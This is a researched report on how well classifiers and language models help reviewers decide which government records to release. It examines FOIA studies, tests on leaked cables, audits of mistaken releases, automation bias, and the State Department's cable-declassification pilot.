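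Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, selected files from two White House lawyers, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, and divided them into about 2,700 paragraphs. Baron, an expert in FOIA law, labelled every paragraph. A second specialist lawyer independently labelled a batch of 447, and the two agreed on 83 per cent. Many of their disagreements concerned talking points for officials and similar documents, on which the courts are also divided. Scored against Baron's labels on that batch, the second lawyer would have an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81 per cent.

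The researchers tested logistic regression, a support vector machine, a tagger that marks where exempt text begins and ends, and a lawyer's list of 12 keywords such as "recommendation" and "candid". The keywords found only about a third of the exempt paragraphs. Of the 20 words that one trained classifier weighted most strongly towards exemption, only "option" was on the lawyer's list. Others, such as "vouchers" and "accreditation", belong to particular policy debates. "Radiation" and "prisoner" counted against exemption. The classifier had evidently learned some of the subjects on which Kagan's colleagues gave advice, and those words would help little with another official's files.

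Baron and colleagues measured this problem by changing the official, the labelling lawyer, or both between training and testing. For each case, the table gives the F1 of the best trained classifier and then the F1 of flagging every paragraph. The last column leaves out headers and signature blocks, which a human reviewer can quickly dismiss.

| Training records | Test records | All paragraphs: best classifier / flag everything | Without headers and signatures: best classifier / flag everything |
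|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan, first lawyer | Kagan, first lawyer (cross-validation) | 70% / 49% | 70% / 55% |
| Rice, first lawyer | Kagan, first lawyer | 54% / 49% | 53% / 55% |
| Kagan, first lawyer | Kagan, both lawyers' agreed labels | 78% / 67% | 73% / 79% |
| Rice, first lawyer | Kagan, both lawyers' agreed labels | 74% / 67% | 78% / 79% |

Baron and colleagues conclude that classifiers can reliably highlight the vast majority of exempt text, with enough precision to be useful. Their cross-validation results support this for a reviewer who labels part of a collection and wants help with the rest. The last column gives much less support for using a trained classifier on a new official's files. When the official or the labels change and the obvious paragraphs are removed, the classifiers do no better than flagging everything. Much of their apparent success in those tests came from recognising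 headers and signatures.

The classifiers also scored lower when the researchers added newspaper articles and other documents that plainly fall outside the exemption. Human reviewers recognise these documents easily, but software that receives one paragraph at a time may flag a newspaper article because it contains an opinion about policy.

### Neural networks and leaked markings

Newer classifiers take account of the words around each word. Google first trained BERT, a neural network, on ordinary text with 15 per cent of the words hidden, so that it had to predict them from the words on both sides. A researcher then trains it further on labelled records. BERT represents "source" differently in "a source in the ministry" and "a source of water", whereas a word-weight classifier treats both as the same word.

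BERT was only slightly more accurate than the best word-weight classifier in a test on leaked cables. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 cables from WikiLeaks, with their official markings as labels. The researchers classed about 52 per cent as sensitive, including those marked Limited Official Use. In five-fold cross-validation with random splits, BERT reached 89.1 per cent accuracy and the best word-weight classifier reached 86.4 per cent. Both found just under 87 per cent of the sensitive cables, so BERT's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms.

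Many cables open each paragraph with a code such as (C) for Confidential, or state their classification in a sentence. A classifier can reproduce the label from these marks alone. Logistic regression scored 99.0 per cent on the raw cables and 86.3 per cent on a sample from which the researchers had removed the marks. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two sets, but the near-perfect score was evidently due mostly to the marks.

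Zainab and colleagues say that earlier researchers who used these cables did not describe removing such marks. Those researchers include Alzhrani and colleagues, who reported an F1 of 0.91 in 2019. Souza and colleagues don't mention removing the marks from the 1970s cables either. However, they reached only 84 per cent accuracy using the message text alone, so leakage as large as in the WikiLeaks cables is unlikely.

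Another limitation was that BERT received at most the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each cable. The median sensitive cable had 276 words, against 64 for the others, so this limit mainly cut text from the sensitive ones. In their September 2026 follow-up on the same 16,000 cables, Zainab and colleagues combined BERT with a similar network, RoBERTa, and used both the first and the last 256 tokens. A separate scorer covered the whole cable, and a small language model settled disagreements about the longer ones. Recall rose from 86.7 to 93.5 per cent, reducing the number of missed sensitive cables from about 1,120 to 540.

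This is a real improvement, but the remaining errors would be hard to catch. Without the language model, the system misclassified 1,484 cables, many with a confidence between 0.9 and 0.98, similar to that of its correct answers. An agency that sent only the uncertain cables to reviewers would release many of the misclassified ones unread.

### Top Secret documents

The WikiLeaks cables include nothing above Secret. In September 2025, Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published a test that included Top Secret documents. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, used declassified documents from the Digital National Security Archive, a published collection, with security levels as labels. They wanted to help officials mark new documents, so they tried to predict the level itself.

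DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, found over 70 per cent of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower level. Its macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each level, was 0.75. This average gives the rare Top Secret class as much weight as the most common one. Word-weight methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of the Top Secret documents. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that the human labels are uncertain. They suggest giving future software the official classification guides, so that it can use the rules as well as past examples.

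McDonald and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks can memorise sensitive details from their training data, and that an outsider may be able to extract those details. An agency that trains a network on closed records might therefore have to guard it as closely as the records, even if the law requires the agency to disclose how its review works.

### Prompted language models

In 2023, Baron and two co-authors tested a prompted language model, GPT-3.5 (then used in ChatGPT), on the deliberative process exemption. It did no better than the older classifiers, although the researchers found its explanations helpful.

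The fullest test so far, Larooij and Graus's *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (May 2026), used the same Clinton White House files with newer labels. Karl Branting and colleagues had divided the text into sentences and labelled those that were deliberative in any context, such as a suggestion that the president announce a new child-care corps. Larooij and Graus used 4,502 sentences, 29 per cent of which had this label. They left out one batch of Kagan's files because only 8 per cent of its sentences had the label, though real files may well look more like that batch.

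The study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial model that runs on Google's computers, with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download. Qwen3.5 9B ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. An agency often cannot send unreviewed records to an outside company without breaking the law or facing political trouble, but it can run a small model on its own equipment, even on a computer with no network connection.

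The simplest of the eight prompts asked whether a sentence would count as deliberative under Exemption 5, without explaining the term. A second added five labelled examples chosen at random, and a third used five that the model had previously got wrong. All the examples came from other batches. A fourth explained the legal test and told the model to work through it in steps, deciding whether the matter was still undecided, whether the sentence expressed an opinion or recommendation, and what conclusion followed. A fifth combined these steps with the difficult examples and correct reasoning for each.

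The other three prompts divided the work among several calls to the same model. In one, a second call checked the first answer and a third broke any tie. The remaining two gave the calls separate roles as predictor, critic and judge, and only one of these two prompts included the difficult examples.

The table compares the main results with those from Branting and colleagues' trained classifiers. F2 is like F1 but gives recall twice the weight of precision. The last row shows the scores for flagging every sentence, calculated from the share of sentences that are deliberative.

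| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62% | 72% | 67% | 70% |
| BERT | 73% | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen, simple question | 71% | 46% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen, reasoning steps | 54% | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Qwen, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 54% | 80% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen, second opinion and tie-break | 77% | 40% | 53% | 44% |
| Gemini, simple question | 55% | 81% | 66% | 74% |
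| Gemini, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 56% | 76% | 64% | 71% |
| Flagging every sentence | 29% | 100% | 45% | 67% |

Larooij and Graus treat recall and F2 as the main measures because a missed redaction can do more harm than an unnecessary one. By those measures, Qwen with the best prompt beats BERT and comes close to Gemini. BERT still leads on F1 and on the correlation between predicted and true labels (0.59 against 0.48). Qwen found about 115 more deliberative sentences than BERT but raised about 530 more false alarms. A developer could also lower BERT's threshold to gain recall and lose some precision, so these results don't show that Qwen is better at distinguishing deliberative sentences from others. Six of the eight Qwen prompts had a lower F2 than flagging every sentence would.

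The evidence for the language models is better in the batch that earlier classifiers had found hardest. Recall there was 75 per cent for Qwen and 83 per cent for Gemini, both with reasoning steps and difficult examples, against 57 per cent for BERT. Larooij and Graus looked at this batch separately because the overall figures may overstate the trained classifiers' performance. Branting and colleagues had pooled all the sentences before dividing them at random, so BERT could be trained on one part of a document and tested on another. The language models had no such training on the files, but the documents and an earlier version of the labels had been public for years and may have been in either model's training data.

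Prompts that helped the small model did not always help the larger one. On the full set, Gemini had its best recall with the simple question, and Qwen with a prompt that spelled out the legal test. An agency would therefore have to retest its prompts each time it changed models. The best Qwen prompt also depended on sentences that people had labelled, so the agency would need some reviewed records of its own.

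The second opinions introduced more errors than they corrected. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which the critic's answer differed from the first answer and the judge's answer matched the critic's. The change was right in 740 cases and wrong in 798. In 476 of the wrong ones, the first answer had correctly flagged a deliberative sentence and the later calls removed the flag.

To see what the models were detecting, the researchers looked at the sentences that every prompt had classified correctly. Only 268 deliberative sentences, about a fifth of the total, met this test. Three-quarters of them contained a word such as "could" or "should", and 85 per cent contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we". Among the correctly classified non-deliberative sentences, the figures were 17 and 35 per cent. Every prompt also caught at least one piece of advice phrased as an order, a bare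 instruction to give one agency "all primary civil authority". But the pattern suggests that typical advice, in which an official says what "we should" do, is the easiest to find.

Larooij and Graus chose affordable models without searching for the strongest available, so others may score higher. Other recent work on local models is less closely related to government review. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model trained on public and synthetic data, including reports of software flaws, company filings and nearly 40,000 generated examples. The model can learn from those examples to recognise a password or a bank account number, but they include no reviewers' decisions about what the public may see.

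### What the public tests leave out

No public collection can include a representative set of records that are still secret. Leaks come closest, but they are a poor sample. The WikiLeaks cables make up an estimated 5 or 6 per cent of those the State Department produced from 2005 to 2010, and Souza and colleagues note that they mention the Wrangel Islands more often than Russia. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016), an earlier study of the same leak, raises the question of whether it contains few Secret documents because officials write few or because officials guard them better. Bass, Albanese and Zampieri built *DISC* (2024), the dataset that Gelbard and Hamilton used, from declassified papers because classified ones are so hard to obtain and share. A high score on any of these collections does not show how well the software would handle the secrets that reviewers most need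 to catch.

The tests also leave out context that reviewers rely on. Branting and colleagues deliberately had people judge each sentence alone, which makes the task easier to score but excludes any sentence that is deliberative only because of the surrounding text. Baron and colleagues treated every document as a draft, so their software never had to distinguish a proposal from a final decision. They also set aside a rule that Congress added in 2016, which lets an agency withhold a passage only if it can foresee harm from releasing it. A reviewer may need to know about current policy and events to judge that harm. Software tested on their labels could therefore correctly identify advice that the agency must still release.

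Most of the cable tests used text that was digital from the start. Souza and colleagues excluded paper records whose text was not available in digital form, though agencies still have large paper backlogs. Scanning adds errors, and Gelbard and Hamilton list noisy scanned text among their main difficulties. In one test sentence from the Clinton files, an article about organ donation is interleaved with one about a fraud case, apparently because the conversion software read across two newspaper columns. The same fault in a cable could separate an informant's name from the words that show who he is.

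None of these researchers tested whether software can recognise another agency's information. The labels on the cables record how sensitive the sender considered the whole message, and the labels on the White House files cover one privilege within one exemption. Software could match every label in these collections and still release a paragraph of CIA reporting without the required referral.

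## How consistently people review, with and without software advice

Human reviewers also miss information that belongs to another agency. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that between 1999 and 2006, agencies took at least 25,315 records off the open shelves of the US National Archives and its presidential libraries because they believed earlier reviewers had released them by mistake. In about 60 per cent of cases, the agency that searched the files thought another agency should have seen the record first. The audit covered all such searches since 1995.

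### Records that agencies took back

The auditors read 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information clearly still met the standard for classification. They called it inappropriate if none did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the proper procedure. They called it questionable if the guide was too vague, if reviewers had treated similar information differently elsewhere in the collection, or if the case needed more research.

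| Who withdrew the records, and from where | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Air Force, various files | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
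| CIA, files behind an online collection | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| All sampled records, as ISOO reported them | | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| The same results, weighted by records withdrawn | 22,053 | | 71% | 17% | 12% |

ISOO's headline figure of 24 per cent inappropriate comes from adding the samples together. The auditors read slightly more records from the CIA's 3,147 than from the Air Force's 17,702, so the CIA's poorer results count for too much. Weighting each sample by the size of its group, as in the last row, halves the figure. The auditors counted all 134 of the emergency agency's records as inappropriate, whatever they contained, because the agency had reclassified records it had itself released, which the order then in force did not allow. They did not sample the remaining 3,262 withdrawn records.

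The audit measures the share of withdrawals that were appropriate. It does not give an error rate for the reviewers who first opened the files, because the agencies searched where they expected problems and nobody sampled the records that stayed open. If the samples are representative, the original reviewers had released about 15,700 records that the auditors thought should have stayed at least partly closed. Many of these cases were minor. Among the appropriate withdrawals from the online collection, about 45 per cent contained nothing classified except a CIA official's name on the distribution list. Nearly all of these involved one of two names, and the CIA had clearly declassified one of them before.

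Some of the records were reviewed more than once, which shows more directly how consistent reviewers were. When CIA reviewers re-examined their first withdrawals from the State Department files, they proposed closing fewer than 1 per cent entirely and releasing 32 per cent in full. The agency still withheld all the records it had first withdrawn, along with an equally large group of unclassified records, to obscure what it wanted to protect. In the online collection, it withdrew about 28 records that had apparently already passed a FOIA review, and neither the CIA nor the Archives noticed.

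In July 2002, a team of experienced reviewers went quickly through nearly 200,000 pages at the Kennedy Library and picked out 405 documents that library staff might have lacked the authority to release. Other agencies later ruled on 399 of them and found that 319 (80 per cent) could be opened in full, 62 contained some classified information and 18 had to stay closed. A referral to another agency can be correct even if that agency then releases the record.

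The audit's results for the library are hard to reconcile. By 2006, the agencies had returned 423 of the library's 816 withdrawn records to the public, at most 153 of them with redactions, so they had judged at least 270 records, a third of the total, fit to open in full. Yet the auditors considered 98 per cent of their sample appropriate for continued classification. Either the auditors sampled mainly records that were still closed, or they and the agencies understood the standard very differently.

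Other mistakes did not involve judgement. In the State Department intelligence files, a reviewer and the Archives miscommunicated in a way that a more accurate classifier would not have prevented. As a result, some records that the State Department and the CIA had meant to withhold were released, and others that they had meant to release were withheld.

### Nuclear information in open files

Congress ordered a much larger search in 1998, when it required the Energy Department to report nuclear weapons information that other agencies had released by mistake. The law divides this information into Restricted Data, which covers matters such as weapon design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which covers the military use of the weapons, including where they are stored. Formerly Restricted Data still needs protection despite its name. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent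 Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) describes 515 documents containing such information among about four million pages of public records. The table compares it with four earlier reports.

| Report | Pages examined | Documents found | Pages with nuclear information | Such pages per million examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, December 1999 | 52 million | 25 | 40 | 0.8 |
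| Department of Energy, May 2001 | 100 million | 288 | 840 | 8 |
| Department of Energy, twelfth report | 1.28 million | 489 | 574 | 448 |
| Department of Energy, twenty-second report | 0.47 million | 116 | 736 | 1,580 |
| Department of Energy, twenty-fifth report | 4.03 million | 515 | 1,193 | 296 |

The highest rate is about 2,000 times the lowest. Reviewers are unlikely to have varied that much in skill, so most of the difference probably comes from which files the department examined. The 515 documents in the 2007 report came from State Department and Army collections and dated from 1950 to 1966. Files from those collections and years were more likely to discuss nuclear weapons than most of the agencies' routine files. An official could make human review look almost perfect by quoting the 1999 rate, or careless by quoting the twenty-second report.

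All five rates measure elusion, the share of released pages that were sensitive. Recall is unknown because the reports don't count the nuclear pages that the original reviewers correctly withheld. The department's own searchers are human and must also have missed some pages, so the true rates are probably higher.

The 2007 report also says that training other agencies' reviewers continues to reduce the rate of improper releases. Outsiders cannot check this because the public version leaves out the years in which agencies declassified the files. One likely reason for the mistakes, according to the report, is that someone had marked the classification wrongly, either at the start or later, in 307 of the 515 documents. But reviewers also missed documents with no such fault, including 117 of the 137 in one Army series. The nuclear information was easy to overlook because it appeared on only 1,193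 of the documents' 9,191 pages, or about two pages in an average document of 18.

Neither the audit nor these searches shows that human review fell short of its own rules. ISOO notes that the executive order's drafters never expected "zero defects". They accepted that agencies would release some records that still met the standard for classification, partly because disclosing most secrets does less harm after 25 years. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because older and simpler designs are the most useful to a country building its first bomb.

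### How often the appeals panel disagrees with agencies

The interagency appeals panel checks for the opposite mistake, wrongful withholding. The National Archives' slides for a public meeting, *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), give the panel's results since 1996. The table adds an early count from ISOO and figures from its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

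| Period | Documents decided | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Agency's decision affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to September 1999 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Over the whole period to 2019, the panel released more information from three out of four documents. That share covers only refusals that were appealed, so it can't show how often agencies wrongly withhold documents overall. Suppose an agency refuses to release 1,000 documents, requesters appeal 20 of the refusals, and the panel changes 15. The agency's error rate could be as low as 1.5 per cent if the 980 refusals that nobody appealed were all right, or as high as 99.5 per cent if they were all wrong.

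Requesters have good reason to appeal the refusals they expect the panel to reverse, and many are specialists. *Unlocking History* (2024), an article in the online law journal LLRX, reports that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. Between 2015 and 2019, the three most successful requesters received decisions on 412 documents, and the panel released at least part of 363 of them, or 88 per cent. The panel also chooses which appeals to hear first. According to the National Archives, it may favour the oldest cases, first-time appellants and issues it has not ruled on.

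The annual figures are erratic because a single appeal can cover many documents. In fiscal 2024, 18 of the 33 documents came from one appeal about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The long wait also affects the results. Another appeal decided that year, about US involvement in Laos in 1961, had a case number from 2014. An agency could have been right to withhold those documents in 2014 even though the panel opened them all a decade later. Many other cases reach the panel because an agency missed a deadline, so there may be no agency judgement to overrule.

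The panel has more time and information than most reviewers do, which may explain some of its disagreement with the agencies. Its staff collect the material and prepare briefing books, and agency representatives then consult specialists and compare each document with related official releases. The panel decided on 436 pages in fiscal 2024, whereas the State Department's reviewers could review up to eight million a year.

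ISCAP's rulings have not always made agencies more consistent. *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (Unredacted, 2017), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of records, praises the panel's fairness but reports no appreciable effect on some agencies' practices. ISOO (2026) responded to the inconsistency with a notice that treats each ruling as a precedent. Agencies must use the ruling in their own reviews and tell the panel about other pending cases it might affect.

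### Experiments with software advice

A controlled experiment could avoid these selection effects by giving the same records to several reviewers chosen for the purpose. Souza and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had not seen any such experiment on how far officials agree about what should be classified. They also found virtually no government investment in such research, although the United States had spent over $16 billion on protecting classified information in 2015. The two FOIA lawyers' agreement on 83 per cent of the White House paragraphs gives some idea of what an experiment might find, but they judged only one privilege under one exemption.

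McDonald and colleagues in the Glasgow group report that seeing a classifier's predictions can help reviewers make accurate decisions more quickly. Larooij and Graus describe the improvement in both accuracy and speed as substantial. These results are encouraging because the group's classifiers were far from perfect. But better average accuracy does not show whether reviewers still catch the sensitive records that the software misses, which agencies also need to know.

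In the process McDonald and colleagues describe, the software classifies a batch of documents and a reviewer then reads all of them. For each sensitive document, the reviewer records which sensitivities apply, which passages they affect and why the information should stay closed. The software learns from these judgements before it classifies the next batch, so it can adapt to sensitivities specific to the collection that a classifier trained only on old decisions might miss.

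This method is called active learning when the software also chooses the documents whose labels are likely to improve it most. It can reduce the number of documents people must label, but those documents are not a random sample, so an agency still needs a separate quality-control sample to estimate prevalence or elusion. If a reviewer accepts a wrong prediction, the software learns from it as a human-confirmed label and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

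McDonald and colleagues warn that software can learn reviewers' unconscious biases in the same way. They add that an audit might trace a bias to an individual, and that reviewers need some assurance that nobody will use these records against them. Without it, a reviewer might find it safer to follow the software's suggestion than to defend a different decision later.

Larooij and Graus report that grouping related documents before review, combined with active learning, made reviewers more efficient. Grouping could also improve consistency, since a reviewer who reads ten reports of the same negotiation together is less likely to withhold a sentence in one and release it in another. But it could also spread a single misjudgement across the whole group, so faster review does not by itself show that the decisions were better.

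### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In records review, it can lead a reviewer to release a sensitive record because the software did not flag it, or to withhold a harmless one because it did.

A little algebra shows how automation bias can exist even when software improves the overall result. Let *r* be the software's recall, *a* the share of correctly flagged records that the reviewer keeps closed, and *m* the share of sensitive records missed by the software that the reviewer catches anyway. The recall of the two together is:

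recall with advice = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

In this example, which uses invented figures for comparison, a reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of sensitive records. With software, the same reviewer catches 95 per cent of the sensitive records the software flags. If the reviewer reads unflagged records as carefully as before, *m*, the share of sensitive records caught among them, stays at 80 per cent. If the reviewer relaxes when there is no flag, *m* might fall to 50 per cent.

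| Software's recall | Reviewer alone | With advice, no automation bias | With advice and automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| 67% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 87.5% | 72.5% |

In the first row, software advice is clearly worthwhile even with automation bias. In a collection with 5,000 sensitive records, a reviewer working alone would release 1,000 of them, while a biased reviewer with software would release 475. Without the bias, the reviewer with software would release 325. An agency that looked only at the overall improvement would not notice those 150 extra releases. They might also be of similar records, since software tends to miss whole classes of records, such as cables with no obviously sensitive words.

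If the software finds fewer than two-thirds of the sensitive records, the biased reviewer would do better without it. This could happen even if the agency changes nothing, because the classifier can become less accurate as new topics appear. If the Glasgow classifier's balanced accuracy of 0.70 meant that it found 70 per cent of sensitive documents, recall with advice in this example would be 81.5 per cent, barely higher than the reviewer's recall without advice.

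Researchers can measure the bias by assigning the same records at random to reviewers with and without predictions, then comparing the two groups on the records where the software was wrong. If the reviewers with predictions do worse, the wrong predictions caused the extra errors. The comparison needs reliable reference labels, preferably from a panel that has not seen the predictions.

Reviewers rarely see a sensitive record that good software has missed, so it is hard to study whether they catch its mistakes. If 5 per cent of records are sensitive and the software has a recall of 90 per cent, about one in every 200 records will be a sensitive one that the software missed. More than three-quarters of reviewers who read 50 records would see none. Researchers can add more mistakes, but participants who notice that the software is often wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at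 work. An agency could instead add a few records whose sensitivity is already known, with deliberately wrong predictions, to the normal workload over several months. It would have to withhold these records from release until the test was over.

### Explanations, confidence scores and hidden predictions

An explanation can help a reviewer reject a false flag. If the software highlights "source" in a sentence about a water source, the mistake is obvious. An explanation is less useful when the software misses something, because nothing is highlighted, and a reviewer may take that as a sign that the page is safe.

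McDonald and colleagues said in 2019 that researchers still had to find out whether explanations help sensitivity reviewers and which kinds are most useful. Larooij and Graus argue in their 2026 paper that useful explanations would further improve the process, but they tested a language model's labels and did not test its explanations on reviewers. They also caution that such explanations can be plausible without being correct. Reviewers' opinions of the explanations would not be enough to show whether they help, since people may like an explanation that misleads them.

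A confidence score helps reviewers only if the software gives lower scores to its wrong predictions. In the test on leaked cables, wrong predictions often scored as high as correct ones, so a reviewer who checked high-scoring predictions less carefully would have missed many errors. Before relying on the scores, an agency would have to check on its own records how often predictions at each score are right.

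Hiding the software's prediction until the reviewer has decided prevents it from influencing that decision. The agency can then send any record on which they disagree to another person. Suppose that in the invented collection of 100,000 records the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the 5,000 sensitive ones and wrongly closes 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the software has 90 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false positive rate. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 100 sensitive records, compared with 1,000 for the reviewer alone, but another person has to review the 14,600 records on which they disagree.

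The reviewer's and the classifier's mistakes will not be fully independent. Both could pass the Secret cable about a hotel booking in Egypt, because nothing in it looks sensitive. Hiding predictions also gives up most of the time that software might save, because someone must read every record without help. An agency could keep more of that saving by hiding predictions only on a random sample. Comparing decisions on that sample with decisions on the rest would also show how much the advice affects reviewers.

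### What a reviewer needs in order to catch mistakes

Human review makes the process safe only if the reviewer can notice and correct errors, which first requires seeing the record. Reviewers who read only what the software flags can reverse wrongful withholdings but cannot prevent the release of anything it missed. Even reviewers who read everything may need information from outside the record. Since 2019, every agency's declassification guide has included standard guidance that reviewers should do additional research and take account of earlier official releases. According to the National Archives, these include testimony to Congress, court filings and government websites. The CIA and the Archives had two chances to notice that 28 records had already passed a FOIA review, and both missed it. Software that showed them a highlighted paragraph and a score would not have helped.

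Reviewers must also know the subject and the current rules. ISOO found that the Air Force's decisions were more likely to be appropriate when they concerned CIA information or the intelligence sources its search was meant to protect. Its decisions were less reliable for information from the other agencies, of which there were at least 20. Many of the Air Force's inappropriate withdrawals involved information released under a later version of its guide, so a reviewer could have followed an earlier version correctly and still made a decision that auditors later considered wrong.

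Guides do not always supply the missing knowledge. In fiscal 2024, ISOO examined nine of the guides that officials use to classify new information and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. A language model given one of these guides would have to fill the same gaps, and the reviewer would have no clear rule to check its answer against.

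How much time reviewers need is harder to judge from this evidence. The Kennedy Library team worked quickly and four-fifths of its referrals proved unnecessary, while the appeals panel takes great care and has a long backlog. Their tasks differed, so the comparison cannot show how many minutes a record needs, but it does suggest that very fast review can reduce accuracy and very careful review can cause delays. If managers set targets that assume reviewers will accept most of the software's predictions, reviewers who stop to check one will fall behind.

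Finally, reviewers need the authority to disagree and a reason to use it. The National Archives controlled access to the shelves from which agencies removed records, but ISOO concluded that it had at times "acquiesced too readily". National Archives staff assumed that every record the CIA identified for withdrawal contained classified information, when the CIA had deliberately included some that did not. They were deferring to another agency, not to software, but a reviewer who receives thousands of predictions from an official system could easily make the same assumption.

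## The State Department's review of diplomatic cables

The State Department's cable programme is the best-documented case of an agency using a classifier to make real declassification decisions. Eric Stein, then the deputy assistant secretary in charge of the department's records, designed it as a project for an AI training course. He explains in the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), the transcript of a public session that September, that he did so because reviewers were opening about 100,000 cables a year and clicking a decision for each, although they normally declassified 98 to 99 per cent of what they read.

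The State Department's slides for the session, *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), include Stein's project charter. He warned there that the existing process would fail by 2025 and hoped to reduce a year's work to weeks. The project covered only electronic records marked Confidential or Secret. Cables suited a first attempt because they share a format and carry subject tags, and because several years of reviewers' decisions on them were available.

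### From the pilot to the 1998 cables

The pilot began in October 2022. Five data scientists worked on it for three months, using more than 300,000 cables. They trained the model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then compared its output with reviewers' decisions about cables from 1997, which staff were reviewing by hand anyway.

Stein told the FOIA Advisory Committee that the first few runs were 50 or 60 per cent accurate, whereas releasing every cable would have been about 97 per cent accurate. Part of the problem was the data. The team had to clean up the names of embassies and consulates, and it traced odd results for harmless cables to the way the database stored those cables. It also reconsidered which terms still indicated a sensitive subject after 25 years.

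By mid-January 2023 the results were good enough for the department to make the pilot a permanent programme. However, the final scores may overstate the model's accuracy if the team kept adjusting the model to match the 1997 decisions. The department's accounts do not mention any 1997 cables set aside for a final test.

Officials disagree about what happened next. In Perspectives on History, Charlston writes that reviewers read a sample of 1998 cables in March 2023 and that data scientists retrained the model on the results. Of the 121,536 classified cables from 1998, the retrained model then marked 72,891 for declassification and 1,427 for continued protection, and left 47,218 undecided.

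The department's data scientists give a different order of events. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a conference poster, attribute the same split to the initial model, before anyone had reviewed a 1998 cable. According to the poster, reviewers then checked some of the output, and the team retrained the model and ran it again. This order is probably right, because the poster gives 3,014 cables for the first check, the same number that Stein (2023), in *Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches*, had given in June alongside the 72,891 and the 1,427. The order matters because Charlston offers the March sample as an easy check on the retrained model, and a model that has already learned from a sample will do well on it.

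### What the accuracy figures measure

The department's slides give the counts for the 1997 test. The table below adds approximate figures for the undecided cables, worked out from the department's statement that 3.47 per cent of the whole set was truly exempt.

| Model's output | Cables | Reviewers had declassified | Reviewers had exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
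| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| No decision | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

Charlston's figure of 99.29 per cent is the share of the model's release decisions that matched the reviewers' decisions (48,361 of 48,707). For the model's exemption decisions, the share was 81.43 per cent (719 of 883). Both figures are precision, so neither measures how many of the exempt cables the model found.

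Reviewers had exempted roughly 2,710 cables. The model marked 719 of these (27 per cent) exempt, marked 346 for release and left the rest to people. It was therefore wrong about a third of the exempt cables it decided. If people had then caught every exempt cable left to them, the whole process would have protected 87 per cent.

The model sorted the cables usefully. Reviewers had exempted 3.47 per cent of the whole set but only 0.71 per cent of the cables that the model marked for release. Releasing those cables unread would therefore lead to about a fifth as many wrongful releases per thousand cables as releasing the whole set unread.

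The slides also compare the model's overall accuracy of 98.97 per cent with a baseline of 96.53 per cent for releasing everything. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the first figure covers only the 49,590 cables that the model decided and the second covers all 78,023. Releasing all of the decided cables would have been right 97.85 per cent of the time, so the model's advantage on the same cables was about one percentage point.

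Charlston describes the model as overprotective by design, and Gorka Garcia-Malene, a committee member from the National Institutes of Health, also thought it leaned towards protection. The thresholds support this view, since the model marked a cable for release only if its score was below 0.01 but marked it exempt if its score was above 0.90. However, the model wrongly marked 346 cables for release and only 164 as exempt. So few cables are exempt that even a very low error rate among those marked for release produces more mistakes than a high error rate among those marked exempt.

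According to Stehle and colleagues, the team seems to have chosen those thresholds to give an error rate of about 1 per cent. If so, the accuracy of nearly 99 per cent reflects the choice of thresholds, and the main finding of the 1997 test was that the model could decide 64 per cent of the cables with them.

The department's FOIA report for 2023 also put agreement with human reviews at 97 to 99 per cent. The upper end fits the 1997 table, but nothing in the table matches 97 per cent. Gio Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, told the FOIA Advisory Committee that agreement was around 96 per cent. The nearest number on her slide is the 96.53 per cent baseline for releasing everything, so she may have read that out by mistake.

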